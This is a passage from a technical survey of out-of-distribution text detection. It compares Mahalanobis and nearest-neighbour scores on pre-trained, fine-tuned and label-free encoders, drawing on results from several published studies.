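The average pairwise cosine of $K$ vectors of equal length cannot be lower than $-1/(K-1)$, because the squared length of their sum cannot be negative. This limit is −0.007 for 150 classes, −0.09 for 12 and −0.25 for 5. Fine-tuning thus moves the class means most of the way towards the widest possible spread. Researchers call a similar effect in image classifiers neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) report in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm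 Shifts* that scores based on class prototypes become stronger as this collapse becomes more pronounced.

Compact classes help a detector only if the encoder places OOD texts away from them. Podolskiy and colleagues saw this separation only after fine-tuning. They conclude that training with ID labels is crucial, though they warn that overfitting to the classification task could spoil the geometry of the embeddings. Their ID and OOD texts are all requests to an assistant, so the two groups differ mainly in what the user wants.

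### Where fine-tuning helps and where it hurts

Uppaal and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base on a wider range of shifts. With 20 Newsgroups as the ID data, they took OOD texts from seven other corpora, including RTE, a collection of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. With IMDB as the ID data, they used SST-2 as the OOD data. Both datasets have the same two sentiment labels, so this was only a background shift. They also split NewsCategory, which comes from a single news site, by topic, with politics, crime and business among the ID topics and food, sports and travel among the OOD topics.

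They fine-tuned the encoder for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, with three different objectives. Cross-entropy, the standard one, raises the probability of the correct class. Task-adaptive pre-training first trains the encoder to predict hidden words in the ID texts, then switches to cross-entropy. Supervised contrastive learning adds a term to cross-entropy that pulls texts with the same label together and pushes other texts apart. The results for cross-entropy were:

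| ID and OOD data | Epochs | ID accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest-neighbour AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 0 | chance | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | 1 | 79.1 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| | 10 | 85.8 | 94.5 | 92.2 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 0 | chance | 99.6 | 96.7 |
| | 1 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 89.4 |
| | 10 | 93.9 | 89.3 | 86.5 |
| NewsCategory, unseen topics | 0 | chance | 55.0 | 81.6 |
| | 1 | 74.5 | 82.9 | 92.7 |
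| | 10 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 92.4 |

The paper's main results give 87.7 instead of 88.7 for cross-entropy on NewsCategory. That row is identical to the one for contrastive learning and is probably a copying error. The difference does not affect the conclusion.

When the OOD texts come from another corpus, the pre-trained encoder detects them nearly perfectly and fine-tuning makes detection worse. This is true of RTE and of the other six OOD corpora for 20 Newsgroups. On those six, the AUROC is 99.0 to 100.0 before fine-tuning and 95.7 to 98.1 after it. Fine-tuning helps when the OOD texts are unseen topics from the same corpus. The pre-trained encoder with the Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance on these, and fine-tuning adds more than 30 points.

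The differences are larger at a fixed threshold. Fine-tuning raised FPR95 from 0 to 28.5 per cent on RTE and from 0.4 to 61.8 per cent on SST-2. On the unseen news topics, it lowered FPR95 from 93.9 to 47.9 per cent, so the fine-tuned detector still accepted almost half of these examples as in-distribution.

The choice of objective mattered much less. After ten epochs, the three objectives' scores differed by at most about 3.5 points on each of these pairs. All three objectives use labels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of further training on the ID texts.

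### Domain clusters and class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the encoder groups texts. Pre-trained RoBERTa puts all texts from one domain in a single tight cluster. For 20 Newsgroups, two class means are on average only 1.5 degrees apart, while a text is on average 4.3 degrees from its class mean, so the classes overlap almost completely. A text from another corpus falls in a different cluster and is easy to detect, but a news article on an unseen topic falls in the same cluster as the ID articles.

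Fine-tuning divides the domain cluster into class clusters. After one epoch, the class means of 20 Newsgroups are 91 degrees apart on average, in line with the perpendicular means that Podolskiy and colleagues observed. The angle between a text and its class mean grows to 20 degrees, but this is small compared with the angle between class means. On NewsCategory, unseen topics fit none of the new clusters well, so they become easier to detect.

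Texts from other corpora have the opposite problem. Fine-tuning trains the encoder to map inputs towards one of its classes, and it does this even with texts from an unfamiliar corpus. According to Uppaal and colleagues, these texts end up between the class clusters they most resemble. Their distance from the ID data then distinguishes them less clearly than it did before fine-tuning.

These angles make the explanation plausible, but they do not determine the Mahalanobis score. Suppose that fine-tuning only shifted and linearly stretched the space, so that each representation $h$ became $Ah + b$ with an invertible matrix $A$. Each class mean would become $A\mu_k + b$ and the covariance $A\Sigma A^\top$, and every distance would stay the same:

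$$\left(A(h-\mu_k)\right)^\top \left(A\Sigma A^\top\right)^{-1} A(h-\mu_k) = (h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$$

Pulling the classes apart therefore does not by itself affect detection if a linear map could produce the same arrangement. Fine-tuning changes the score only if it changes the representation in some other way, such as moving ID and OOD texts differently or mixing a useful feature with noise.

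### When to stop fine-tuning

Detection of texts from other corpora got worse as fine-tuning went on, so Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early. This works best on IMDB, where stopping after one epoch instead of ten barely changes accuracy and leaves the Mahalanobis score's AUROC 5.8 points higher. It is less worthwhile on 20 Newsgroups, where stopping after one epoch leaves AUROC only 1.6 points higher with RTE as the out-of-distribution data and lowers accuracy by 6.7 points.

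On the NewsCategory split, early stopping worsens both the Mahalanobis score and the accuracy. The nearest-neighbour score peaks at 93.4 after three epochs but loses only one point by the tenth. A developer without OOD examples cannot tell which of these situations applies, but can still see when accuracy on held-out ID texts stops improving. Further training is hard to justify after that point.

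Much of the decline also happens too early for early stopping to prevent. On RTE, the Mahalanobis score loses 5.5 points over ten epochs, 3.9 of them in the first. The decline does not occur in every experiment, however. Colombo and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning hurt every combination of score and encoder except the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa. Their figures are averages over many pairs of data sets, which may hide a decline on some pairs.

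Training only the classification layer leaves the pre-trained representations intact. Uppaal and colleagues tried this on 20 Newsgroups and reached 61 per cent accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86 per cent after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. A single frozen RoBERTa is therefore a poor choice when the system has to classify texts as well as reject out-of-distribution ones.

Fine-tuning makes distance scores worse at detecting text from other corpora, but they still do better than scores based on the classifier's output. After ten epochs of fine-tuning on 20 Newsgroups, with RTE as the out-of-distribution data, MSP had an AUROC of 83.3 and the energy score 85.3, both about ten points below the Mahalanobis score.

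### No fine-tuning does not mean no labels

Uppaal and colleagues' "zero-shot" detector leaves the encoder unchanged, but its Mahalanobis score still requires a label for every ID text. How much those labels can contribute depends on the number of classes, because with $K$ classes they affect at most $K-1$ of the 768 directions, which is one for IMDB and 19 for 20 Newsgroups. Labels therefore probably contribute very little to the near-perfect result on IMDB and SST-2, though Uppaal and colleagues did not test the score with a single mean shared by all classes.

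The nearest-neighbour score on the pre-trained encoder needs no ID labels. On the unseen news topics it reaches 81.6, 26.6 points more than the Mahalanobis score on the same representations, and on most of the other corpora it is as good as the Mahalanobis score. The pre-trained encoder therefore does represent differences between news topics, and much of the Mahalanobis score's failure on them comes from using those differences poorly.

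The likely cause is noise from directions unrelated to the topic. Such noise also worsened detection with pre-trained BERT on CLINC150 until Ren and colleagues used a relative score that excluded those directions.

How much label-based training appears to help also depends on the choice of score. On the NewsCategory split, ten epochs of fine-tuning add 33.7 points to the Mahalanobis score but only 10.8 to the nearest-neighbour score. The nearest-neighbour gain is the better estimate of what fine-tuning adds to the encoder, because the Mahalanobis gain partly reflects how badly that score handles the pre-trained representations.

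### What fine-tuning removes

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found the same reversal on eight pairs of data sets. Like Uppaal and colleagues, they compute class means for the pre-trained encoder as well as the fine-tuned one. Four of the pairs have mainly a background shift, including two for detecting toxic language that combine tweets with longer Wikipedia comments (the Jigsaw data set). The other four have a semantic shift, with unseen news topics or unsupported requests. The table gives the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa-base, averaged over five runs.

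| ID data | OOD data | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5 | 47.8 | 8.2 |
| Twitter | Jigsaw | 44.4 | 88.5 | 53.4 |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 73.7 | 96.3 | 85.9 |
| NewsCategory | unseen topics | 90.1 | 58.2 | 64.8 |
| AGNews | unseen topics | 87.6 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| ROSTD | unsupported requests | 31.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| CLINC150 | unsupported requests | 73.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |

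Fine-tuning hurts detection in all four background shifts and helps in all four semantic shifts. But the pre-trained encoder is far from perfect on the toxicity data, so the near-perfect results on sentiment data and 20 Newsgroups do not generalize to all background shifts.

Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning destroys general linguistic features that the classification task doesn't need. To test this, they saved the encoder at several points during fine-tuning on SST-2 and trained small classifiers on its representations. One classifier predicted sentence length, which alone could separate IMDB reviews (230 tokens on average) from SST-2 sentences (19). The other detected whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning continued, the accuracy of both classifiers fell, as did the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews as out-of-distribution, while sentiment accuracy generally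 rose.

This explanation requires fine-tuning to make the length information noisier or remove it. If fine-tuning only shrank the part of the representation that encodes length, the covariance would shrink with it and the Mahalanobis distance would not change. In the earlier two-dimensional example, point A deviates by 0.5 in a direction with variance 0.01, which adds 25 to its score. If fine-tuning added independent noise with variance 0.09 to that direction, the same deviation would add only 2.5. The falling accuracy of the small classifiers is consistent with such a loss of information.

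That evidence is only a correlation, so Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. They tested an optimiser that keeps the weights near their pre-trained values, a higher learning rate for the classification layer, and a method that trains this layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. Average FPR95 changed as follows:

| Training | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
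| No fine-tuning | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Optimiser that stays near the pre-trained weights | 78.4 | 33.1 |
| Higher learning rate for the classification layer | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| Classification layer first, then all layers | 60.3 | 41.6 |

The last method recovers about 40 per cent of the loss under background shift, which supports the explanation, but it also makes semantic shifts harder to detect. The other two methods recover little, so keeping the general features while fine-tuning a single network is difficult.

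This loss matters only if the detector is supposed to reject inputs with just a background shift. Chen and colleagues defend rejecting them as a cautious policy for systems where errors have serious consequences.

### Combining the two encoders

Chen and colleagues' remedy, called GNOME, keeps a copy of the pre-trained encoder and runs each text through both versions. It standardises the two Mahalanobis scores and averages them:

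$$d_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x) - m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x) - m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each score on held-out ID texts. Without standardisation, the score with the larger spread would dominate the average. Standardisation lowered FPR95 from 44.0 to 36.9 per cent under background shift but raised it from 33.3 to 36.1 per cent under semantic shift.

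GNOME averages 36.5 per cent over all eight pairs, compared with 50.3 for the pre-trained encoder and 57.4 for the fine-tuned one. Combining two separately fine-tuned encoders only lowered the average to 56.1, so ordinary ensembling does not explain the gain. GNOME requires a second pass through an encoder for every text. It is a sensible choice when the type of shift is unknown, but a developer who expects only unsupported intents does slightly better with the fine-tuned encoder alone.

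The combination also depends on the quality of the pre-trained representations, which varies widely between encoders. Before fine-tuning, the average FPR95 under background shift was 60.6 per cent for BERT-base, twice the figure for RoBERTa-base, and 58.7 per cent for RoBERTa-large. After fine-tuning, all three encoders were within about four points of each other.

The results also depend on how the text's vector is taken from the encoder. Chen and colleagues normally used the special token at the start of the text. When they instead averaged all tokens from the first and last layers, the pre-trained encoder's FPR95 fell from 70.7 to 47.5 per cent under semantic shift but rose from 29.9 to 36.0 per cent under background shift. The fall under semantic shift closes more than half of the gap to the fine-tuned encoder without any training. Uppaal and colleagues had found almost no difference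 between the start token and the token average, but they compared them only on other corpora, where both already scored near 100.

### Training with labels in a different way

Cross-entropy is only one way to use labels in the encoder. In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) proposed treating the known classes as OOD examples for one another. They reasoned that an encoder trained to separate these classes widely may also learn features that separate unknown inputs from known ones. They added one of two terms to the cross-entropy loss and tested both versions with RoBERTa-large.

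The supervised contrastive loss, which Uppaal and colleagues later used as well, compares directions. For a batch of $M$ texts with representations $z_i$ scaled to length one, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scl}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \ne i} e^{z_i^\top z_a/\tau}}$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other texts with the same label as text $i$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to similar texts. Its gradient becomes very small once the classes are reasonably distinct. The margin-based loss uses squared distances between the unscaled representations:

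$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{DM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \lVert h_i - h_p\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n \in N(i)} \max\left(0,\; \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n\rVert^2\right)\right]$$

Here $N(i)$ contains the texts with other labels. The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch. If $\xi$ is 4, two texts from different classes contribute to the loss at a squared distance of 3 but not at 5. The loss therefore pushes every pair from different classes further apart than the most distant pair within any class.

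With OOD texts from other tasks, the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score was:

| ID data | Cross-entropy only | With contrastive loss | With margin-based loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18.3 | 26.6 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| TREC | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7.3 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| Average | 7.3 | 10.5 | 1.7 |

The margin-based loss improves detection on all four data sets, while the contrastive loss worsens it on three. Neither changes classification accuracy much. Whether training with labels leads to poor detection across corpora therefore depends on the loss function.

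The same method did little to improve detection of unseen classes. Zhou and colleagues held out one random class from 20 Newsgroups or TREC and averaged the results over five trials. The margin-based loss raised the AUROC from 77.2 to 78.5 on 20 Newsgroups and from 75.5 to 76.6 on TREC, and no method they tested exceeded 80. Separating the known classes widely evidently does not ensure that an unknown class falls between them.

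Chen and colleagues tested the margin-based loss on their own data. Under background shift, it lowered the average FPR95 from 81.0 to 51.7 per cent, mostly because of the sentiment data. Under semantic shift, it raised FPR95 from 33.9 to 37.6 per cent. Their regularisation experiments showed the same trade-off, but with less improvement under background shift relative to the deterioration under semantic shift.

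*Position*, a critical essay on detectors that rely on supervised classifiers, argues that these detectors have no simple fix, because a classifier trained only on known classes cannot be expected to recognise anything else. A classifier of cats and dogs, for example, may confidently misclassify an airplane. The modest gains on held-out classes fit this argument. But fine-tuning improves detection a lot on CLINC150 and NewsCategory, so features learned from known classes are not useless for detection.

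### Features of structure instead of meaning

The pre-trained encoder's advantage on other corpora may come largely from the form of the texts. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) describes a detector that relies almost entirely on form. It uses BERT's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token influences the representation of another. Two tokens count as close if at least one attends strongly to the other. The method connects the closest tokens first, then gradually adds longer connections and records when groups of tokens merge and when loops appear and close. It summarizes these records in twelve numbers for each of BERT's 144 attention heads, and together these numbers form the text's vector.

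The ID data were HuffPost articles on politics and entertainment. The table compares the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on these topological features with that on BERT's usual representation:

| OOD data | Usual, pre-trained | Usual, fine-tuned | Topological, pre-trained | Topological, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 79.9 | 81.4 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 89.7 | 94.9 | 56.3 | 52.1 |
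| HuffPost business articles | 63.8 | 88.5 | 54.3 | 56.8 |

The topological features detect film reviews well but are close to chance on other news. Fine-tuning hardly changes them, which Pollano and colleagues attribute to the features' dependence on sentence structure. With the usual representation, fine-tuning adds 24.7 points on the unseen business topic, similar to the gain Uppaal and colleagues found on NewsCategory.

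The film reviews are an exception to the claim that pre-trained models detect other corpora almost perfectly. Pre-trained BERT often placed reviews near entertainment articles about films, and 70.4 per cent of them passed as in-distribution at the FPR95 threshold. After fine-tuning this rose to 85.2 per cent, although the AUROC improved slightly. At least for BERT, a different corpus with overlapping subject matter can lie close to the in-distribution data in the pre-trained space, which makes it hard to detect.

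### Large language models

The encoders in the experiments above have at most a few hundred million parameters. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They represented each text by the vector of its last token, because LLaMA processes text from left to right and only that vector depends on the whole text.

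With SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups as the ID data instead, the frozen models already had a Mahalanobis AUROC of at least 99.1 at every size. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model changed the AUROC from 99.1 to 99.3 on SST-2 and from 99.7 to 99.5 on 20 Newsgroups, so it did almost none of the harm to detection seen with smaller encoders.

For unseen classes, Liu and colleagues used the banking and travel intents of CLINC150 and held out half of each group. They compared the Mahalanobis score with a cosine score, which finds the most similar ID text by direction alone:

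| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, frozen | 89.6 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| 13 billion, frozen | 90.5 | 90.3 | 94.2 | 92.2 |
| 30 billion, frozen | 89.5 | 91.0 | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| 65 billion, frozen | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned | 95.8 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model still improves detection of unseen intents by 6 to 9 points. But the frozen model scores much higher than pre-trained RoBERTa did on unseen news topics, and the largest frozen model comes close to the small fine-tuned one. On the banking intents, even the smallest frozen LLaMA beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 82.1. RoBERTa often confused questions about bills with questions about account balances.

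The cosine score on a frozen model uses no ID labels at any stage. With a 65-billion-parameter model, it reaches 95.6 on banking and 97.6 on travel, so a large model can detect closely related intents without learning their labels. But these tests are narrower than the full CLINC150 benchmark, where Zhang and colleagues' label-free likelihood ratio with Llama 2 trailed the labelled RoBERTa detector by 6.5 points.

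The fine-tuning method probably explains part of the milder damage. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA to write the name of the correct class after the text, which resembles its original task of predicting the next token. They also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. When they replaced the text output with an ordinary classification layer, the model overfitted more and detection got worse, especially for the distance scores. Both versions were trained with labels, so the difference between them is further evidence that the training objective matters.

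Liu and colleagues attribute LLaMA's strength to more evenly spread representations. The average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 queries is 0.9991 for pre-trained RoBERTa-large (an angle of about 2 degrees) and 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA (about 62 degrees). This could explain why cosine similarity works well on LLaMA. It is a weaker explanation for the Mahalanobis score's performance, because that score subtracts the mean and rescales every direction, so it can handle vectors that all point roughly the same way.

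The cosine score has a clearer advantage when there are few texts. With one text per class, each class mean is the text itself, so all deviations are zero and there is no covariance to estimate. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of exactly 50 on every data set. After LLaMA was fine-tuned on the same texts, the cosine score still reached 90.5 on banking and 99.1 on 20 Newsgroups.

More recent work continues to use large models without fine-tuning. *Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) studies them on OOD queries from the same domain as the supported intents, the case in which smaller pre-trained encoders did worst. *ReMaD* uses Mahalanobis distances in a frozen model for both classification and OOD detection, which would remove the need for a fine-tuned classifier, though it still groups the data into clusters with separate means. In February 2026, *AP-OOD* still described OOD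 detection for language as underexplored. The LLaMA results come from models that are now several generations old, so the gap between frozen and fine-tuned models on unseen intents may be smaller today.

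## Detectors built with few, wrong or no labels

Several cases fall between having a full set of correct intent labels and having none. Some labels may be wrong, each class may have only a few, or the labels may be estimates from a clustering algorithm.

### Wrong labels

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 after giving some of the training images random labels, and fitted the Mahalanobis detector with the same labels. In a separate test, they reduced the number of training images. The Mahalanobis score keeps a high AUROC in both tests while MSP and ODIN do not, though the paper shows these results only as plots.

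The formulas for the fit explain part of this. Suppose that the classes are equally common and that a share $q$ of the training inputs get a label drawn at random. The inputs labelled $k$ are then a mixture of class $k$ and a random sample of all classes. If the representations stay the same and the sample is large, the fitted means and covariance are

$$\mu_k^{(q)} = (1-q)\,\mu_k + q\,\mu_0, \qquad \Sigma^{(q)} = \Sigma + q(2-q)\,\Sigma_b$$

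where $\mu_0$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma_b$ the between-class covariance. With $q = 0$ this is the class-conditional fit. With $q = 1$ all the class means coincide and the covariance is the total one, which gives the marginal score. Random labels in the fit therefore affect only the directions that separate the class means, at most nine of 512 for CIFAR-10. On that network the marginal score detected SVHN images exactly as well as the class-conditional score, so even completely random labels in the fit would have cost almost nothing there.

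In the earlier two-dimensional example, the classes are centred at $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, point A is directly above the right-hand class, and point B is halfway between the classes. If 10 per cent of the labels are random, the fitted means move to $-2.7$ and $2.7$ and the horizontal variance rises from 1 to 2.71. A's score stays at 25, but B's drops from 9 to 2.7. A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ID points is at least 3.8, so the detector now accepts B. A small share of wrong labels can thus make the detector miss an input between classes without affecting its ability to detect inputs that deviate in any other direction.

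This calculation leaves out the encoder, which also learned from the random labels in Lee and colleagues' test. Training the encoder on clean labels and fitting the detector on noisy ones, or the reverse, would separate the effects of label noise on each. Real annotation errors are also rarely random. Annotators tend to confuse similar intents, which pulls the means of those intents together and leaves the others unchanged.

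### Few labels, or a frozen encoder

When labelled texts are scarce, unlabelled ones can still supply the covariance, as in the few-shot experiments on ROSTD.

Freezing the encoder saves computation, but the detector may still need labels. *ReMaD* calls its method tuning-free because it changes no weights and searches for no settings, but the method needs a labelled training set to compute one mean per class and the within-class covariance. It then keeps only the directions with the most within-class variance, enough to cover 99 per cent of the total, or 95 per cent if the variance is spread over many directions.

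The experiments use three versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The reduced score beat both Euclidean distance and the plain Mahalanobis score in 22 of 24 comparisons, though often by less than a point. The largest gains came when the OOD images were clearly different from ImageNet, where the AUROC of the original CLIP rose from 77.4 to 82.5. Discarding low-variance directions would have hurt Kamoi and Kobayashi's fine-tuned ResNet, because those directions carried most of its OOD signal. In a frozen encoder, these directions seem to carry more noise, as they did in pre-trained BERT on CLINC150.

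Labels matter most when the encoder does poorly on the task without them. On microscope images of breast cancer cells, CLIP classified 31.5 per cent correctly from written class names and 80.9 per cent with ReMaD's class means. *ReMaD* leaves few-shot use to future work and tests no text encoders.

### Clusters in place of classes

A developer with many texts and no labels can group the texts with a clustering algorithm. K-means, the simplest method, starts with $K$ centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its texts, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The group numbers then serve as pseudo-labels, which can replace real labels in computing the class means and covariance, in training the encoder, or in both.

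Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, used pseudo-labels to train image encoders. They obtained them from SCAN, a clustering method with three steps:

1. A network learns to give two altered versions of the same image similar representations and different images different ones, which is called contrastive learning.
2. A classifier learns to put each image in the same cluster as its nearest neighbours, while keeping the clusters equal in size.
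3. The classifier trains further on its own assignments.

They then took a separate pre-trained network, fine-tuned it for five epochs to predict the clusters, and averaged its weights over the epochs. The OOD score was the distance to the nearest training image. With a ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the results were:

| Use of clusters | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, pre-trained network unchanged | 86.5 |
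| Fine-tuning on K-means clusters | 87.3 |
| Running SCAN on the pre-trained network itself | 89.3 |
| Fine-tuning on SCAN clusters | 93.3 |

Most of the gain came from the quality of the clusters, since K-means added less than one point and SCAN almost seven. SCAN's clusters matched the true classes for 88.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. With a stronger network, a vision transformer, the method reached 96.7 on a near-OOD task. A similar method by other researchers reached 98.4, or 1.7 points more, using true labels instead of guessed ones, but it also used a different score, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

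"Without class labels" here means without labels for the ID data. The CIFAR-10 experiments used networks pre-trained on ImageNet, which has its own class labels. For a second test on 30 ImageNet classes, Cohen and colleagues switched to CLIP to avoid those labels. With photographs of birds as OOD data, fine-tuning on clusters raised the AUROC from 93.8 to between 98.3 and 99.1. The best result came from 10 clusters for the 30 classes, so the two numbers do not have to match.

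They scored images by nearest-neighbour distance because clustering mistakes can distort the Mahalanobis score. A few images assigned to the wrong cluster shift that cluster's mean only slightly but can greatly inflate its covariance, and the detector then accepts OOD images that fall in the enlarged region. Nearest-neighbour distance uses no cluster assignments once the encoder is trained. In their comparison, neither score was best on every data set.

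### When clusters match the classes

K-means recovers the classes only if they account for the largest differences between texts in the encoder's space. Suppose two classes have means $(0, 0.3)$ and $(0, -0.3)$, with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The classes are six vertical standard deviations apart, as in the earlier example, but most of the variance is horizontal. K-means therefore splits the texts into a left and a right half, each containing equal numbers from both classes.

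The point $(0,0)$ lies between the classes and scores $0.3^2/0.01 = 9$ with the true labels. The clusters reflect a real difference between texts, but not the one that separates the classes. Their means are about $(-0.8, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0)$, with a horizontal variance of 0.36 and a vertical variance of 0.10. When the clusters replace the true labels, the same point scores only about 1.8, below the average ID score of 2.

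A text encoder may group requests by length or by whether they are phrased as questions. In pre-trained RoBERTa, the topics of 20 Newsgroups overlap almost completely, so clustering its raw representations is unlikely to recover them. Fine-tuning with labels would separate the topics, but with labels, clustering would be unnecessary. Label-free methods therefore try to improve the representations and the clusters together.

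Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, did this for text by combining clustering with contrastive learning. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to the representations, which is a weighted sum of several Gaussians:

$$d(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

This resembles the class-conditional Mahalanobis score, except that the groups come from the data rather than from labels, and a text's closeness to each group counts toward its score. On three of four data sets, the method came close to detectors that use labels. A practical drawback is that the number of classes must be known, as Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*.

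Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Improving Unsupervised Out-of-domain detection through Pseudo Labeling and Learning*, also cluster the texts, then train the encoder on the clusters. They argue that earlier label-free detectors struggle because they treat the ID data as a single domain when the data often contain several. This is the same objection as the one to the marginal score, but applied to how the encoder is trained.

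Two of the limits that Cohen and colleagues list also apply to text. Many clustering methods assume groups of similar size. CLINC150 meets this condition, with 100 training queries per intent, but requests to a real assistant would not. The choice of method also affects which differences the clusters capture. Cohen and colleagues suggest, for example, that suitable alterations of the images could make the clusters reflect colour. Choosing which differences matter brings in some human judgement about the classes, even without labels. Label-free image detection remains an active topic, and *ClusterMine* (2025) takes its concepts from text corpora.

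### A Mahalanobis detector with no labels at all

Xu and colleagues do without clusters. They treat all ID texts as one group but measure distances in every layer of the encoder, because they found no single layer that worked well on all data. For each layer $\ell$, they average the token vectors of a text into a representation $h_\ell$, compute the mean $\hat\mu_\ell$ and the covariance $\hat\Sigma_\ell$ of all ID texts, and measure

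$$M_\ell(x) = (h_\ell - \hat\mu_\ell)^\top \hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1} (h_\ell - \hat\mu_\ell)$$

A base-size encoder has 12 layers, so each text becomes a list of 12 marginal scores. The detector combines them into a weighted sum:

$$d(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} w_\ell \, M_\ell(x)$$

With equal weights, this would be the Mahalanobis distance for all 12 layers joined into one vector of 9,216 entries, assuming that different layers are uncorrelated. That assumption makes the fit feasible because it requires only 12 separate covariance matrices, with 3.5 million distinct values in total, instead of a full matrix with 42 million.

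The weights come from a one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around a single group of examples and allows a small share of them to fall outside. It needs only ID texts, whereas Lee and colleagues fitted their layer weights on both ID and OOD images. Xu and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{R,\,w,\,\xi} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\ell w_\ell M_\ell(x_i) \le R^2 + \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

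Here $R^2$ is the boundary, $\xi_i$ is the amount by which text $i$ exceeds it, and $\nu$ controls the penalty for exceeding it. The problem as printed has a useless solution, because setting every weight and $R$ to zero meets all the constraints with no penalty. A standard one-class support vector machine includes a term that prevents this, and the experiments presumably used that version.

They also tune the encoder in two ways, neither of which requires task labels. Masked-word tuning continues BERT's original training on the ID texts by hiding words and predicting them. Public-text tuning trains the encoder to tell ID texts from an equal number of sentences from books and Wikipedia. The AUROC values were:

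| Detector | SST, BERT | SST, RoBERTa | CLINC150, BERT | CLINC150, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, no Mahalanobis distance | 92.7 | 89.8 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| 12 Euclidean distances | 90.1 | 99.5 | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| 12 Mahalanobis distances | 93.3 | 99.8 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| with masked-word tuning | 93.6 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 80.1 |
| with public-text tuning | 97.0 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| with both | 98.1 | 99.9 | 82.1 | 84.4 |

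The OOD texts for SST come from four other corpora, and RoBERTa detects them almost perfectly without labels or tuning. Uppaal and colleagues got similar results from a frozen RoBERTa, but they used one mean per class. Xu and colleagues' result confirms that detecting texts from other corpora doesn't require those class means.

Detection is much harder on CLINC150. Euclidean distances from the same 12 layers are barely better than chance there, so dividing by the covariance matters more than having 12 layers. The table has no Mahalanobis score from a single layer, so it doesn't show how much the additional layers contribute. Both kinds of tuning help, and together they add 5.4 points for BERT and 5.8 for RoBERTa.

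Public-text tuning also produces a classifier whose output could serve as an OOD score. With BERT, this score reached 68.3 on CLINC150, 13 points below the Mahalanobis distances from the same encoder. Requests that fit no intent still look like requests, so a classifier trained to separate requests from encyclopedia sentences tends to accept them. The training still improves the encoder's representations, even though it teaches the wrong task for detecting such requests.

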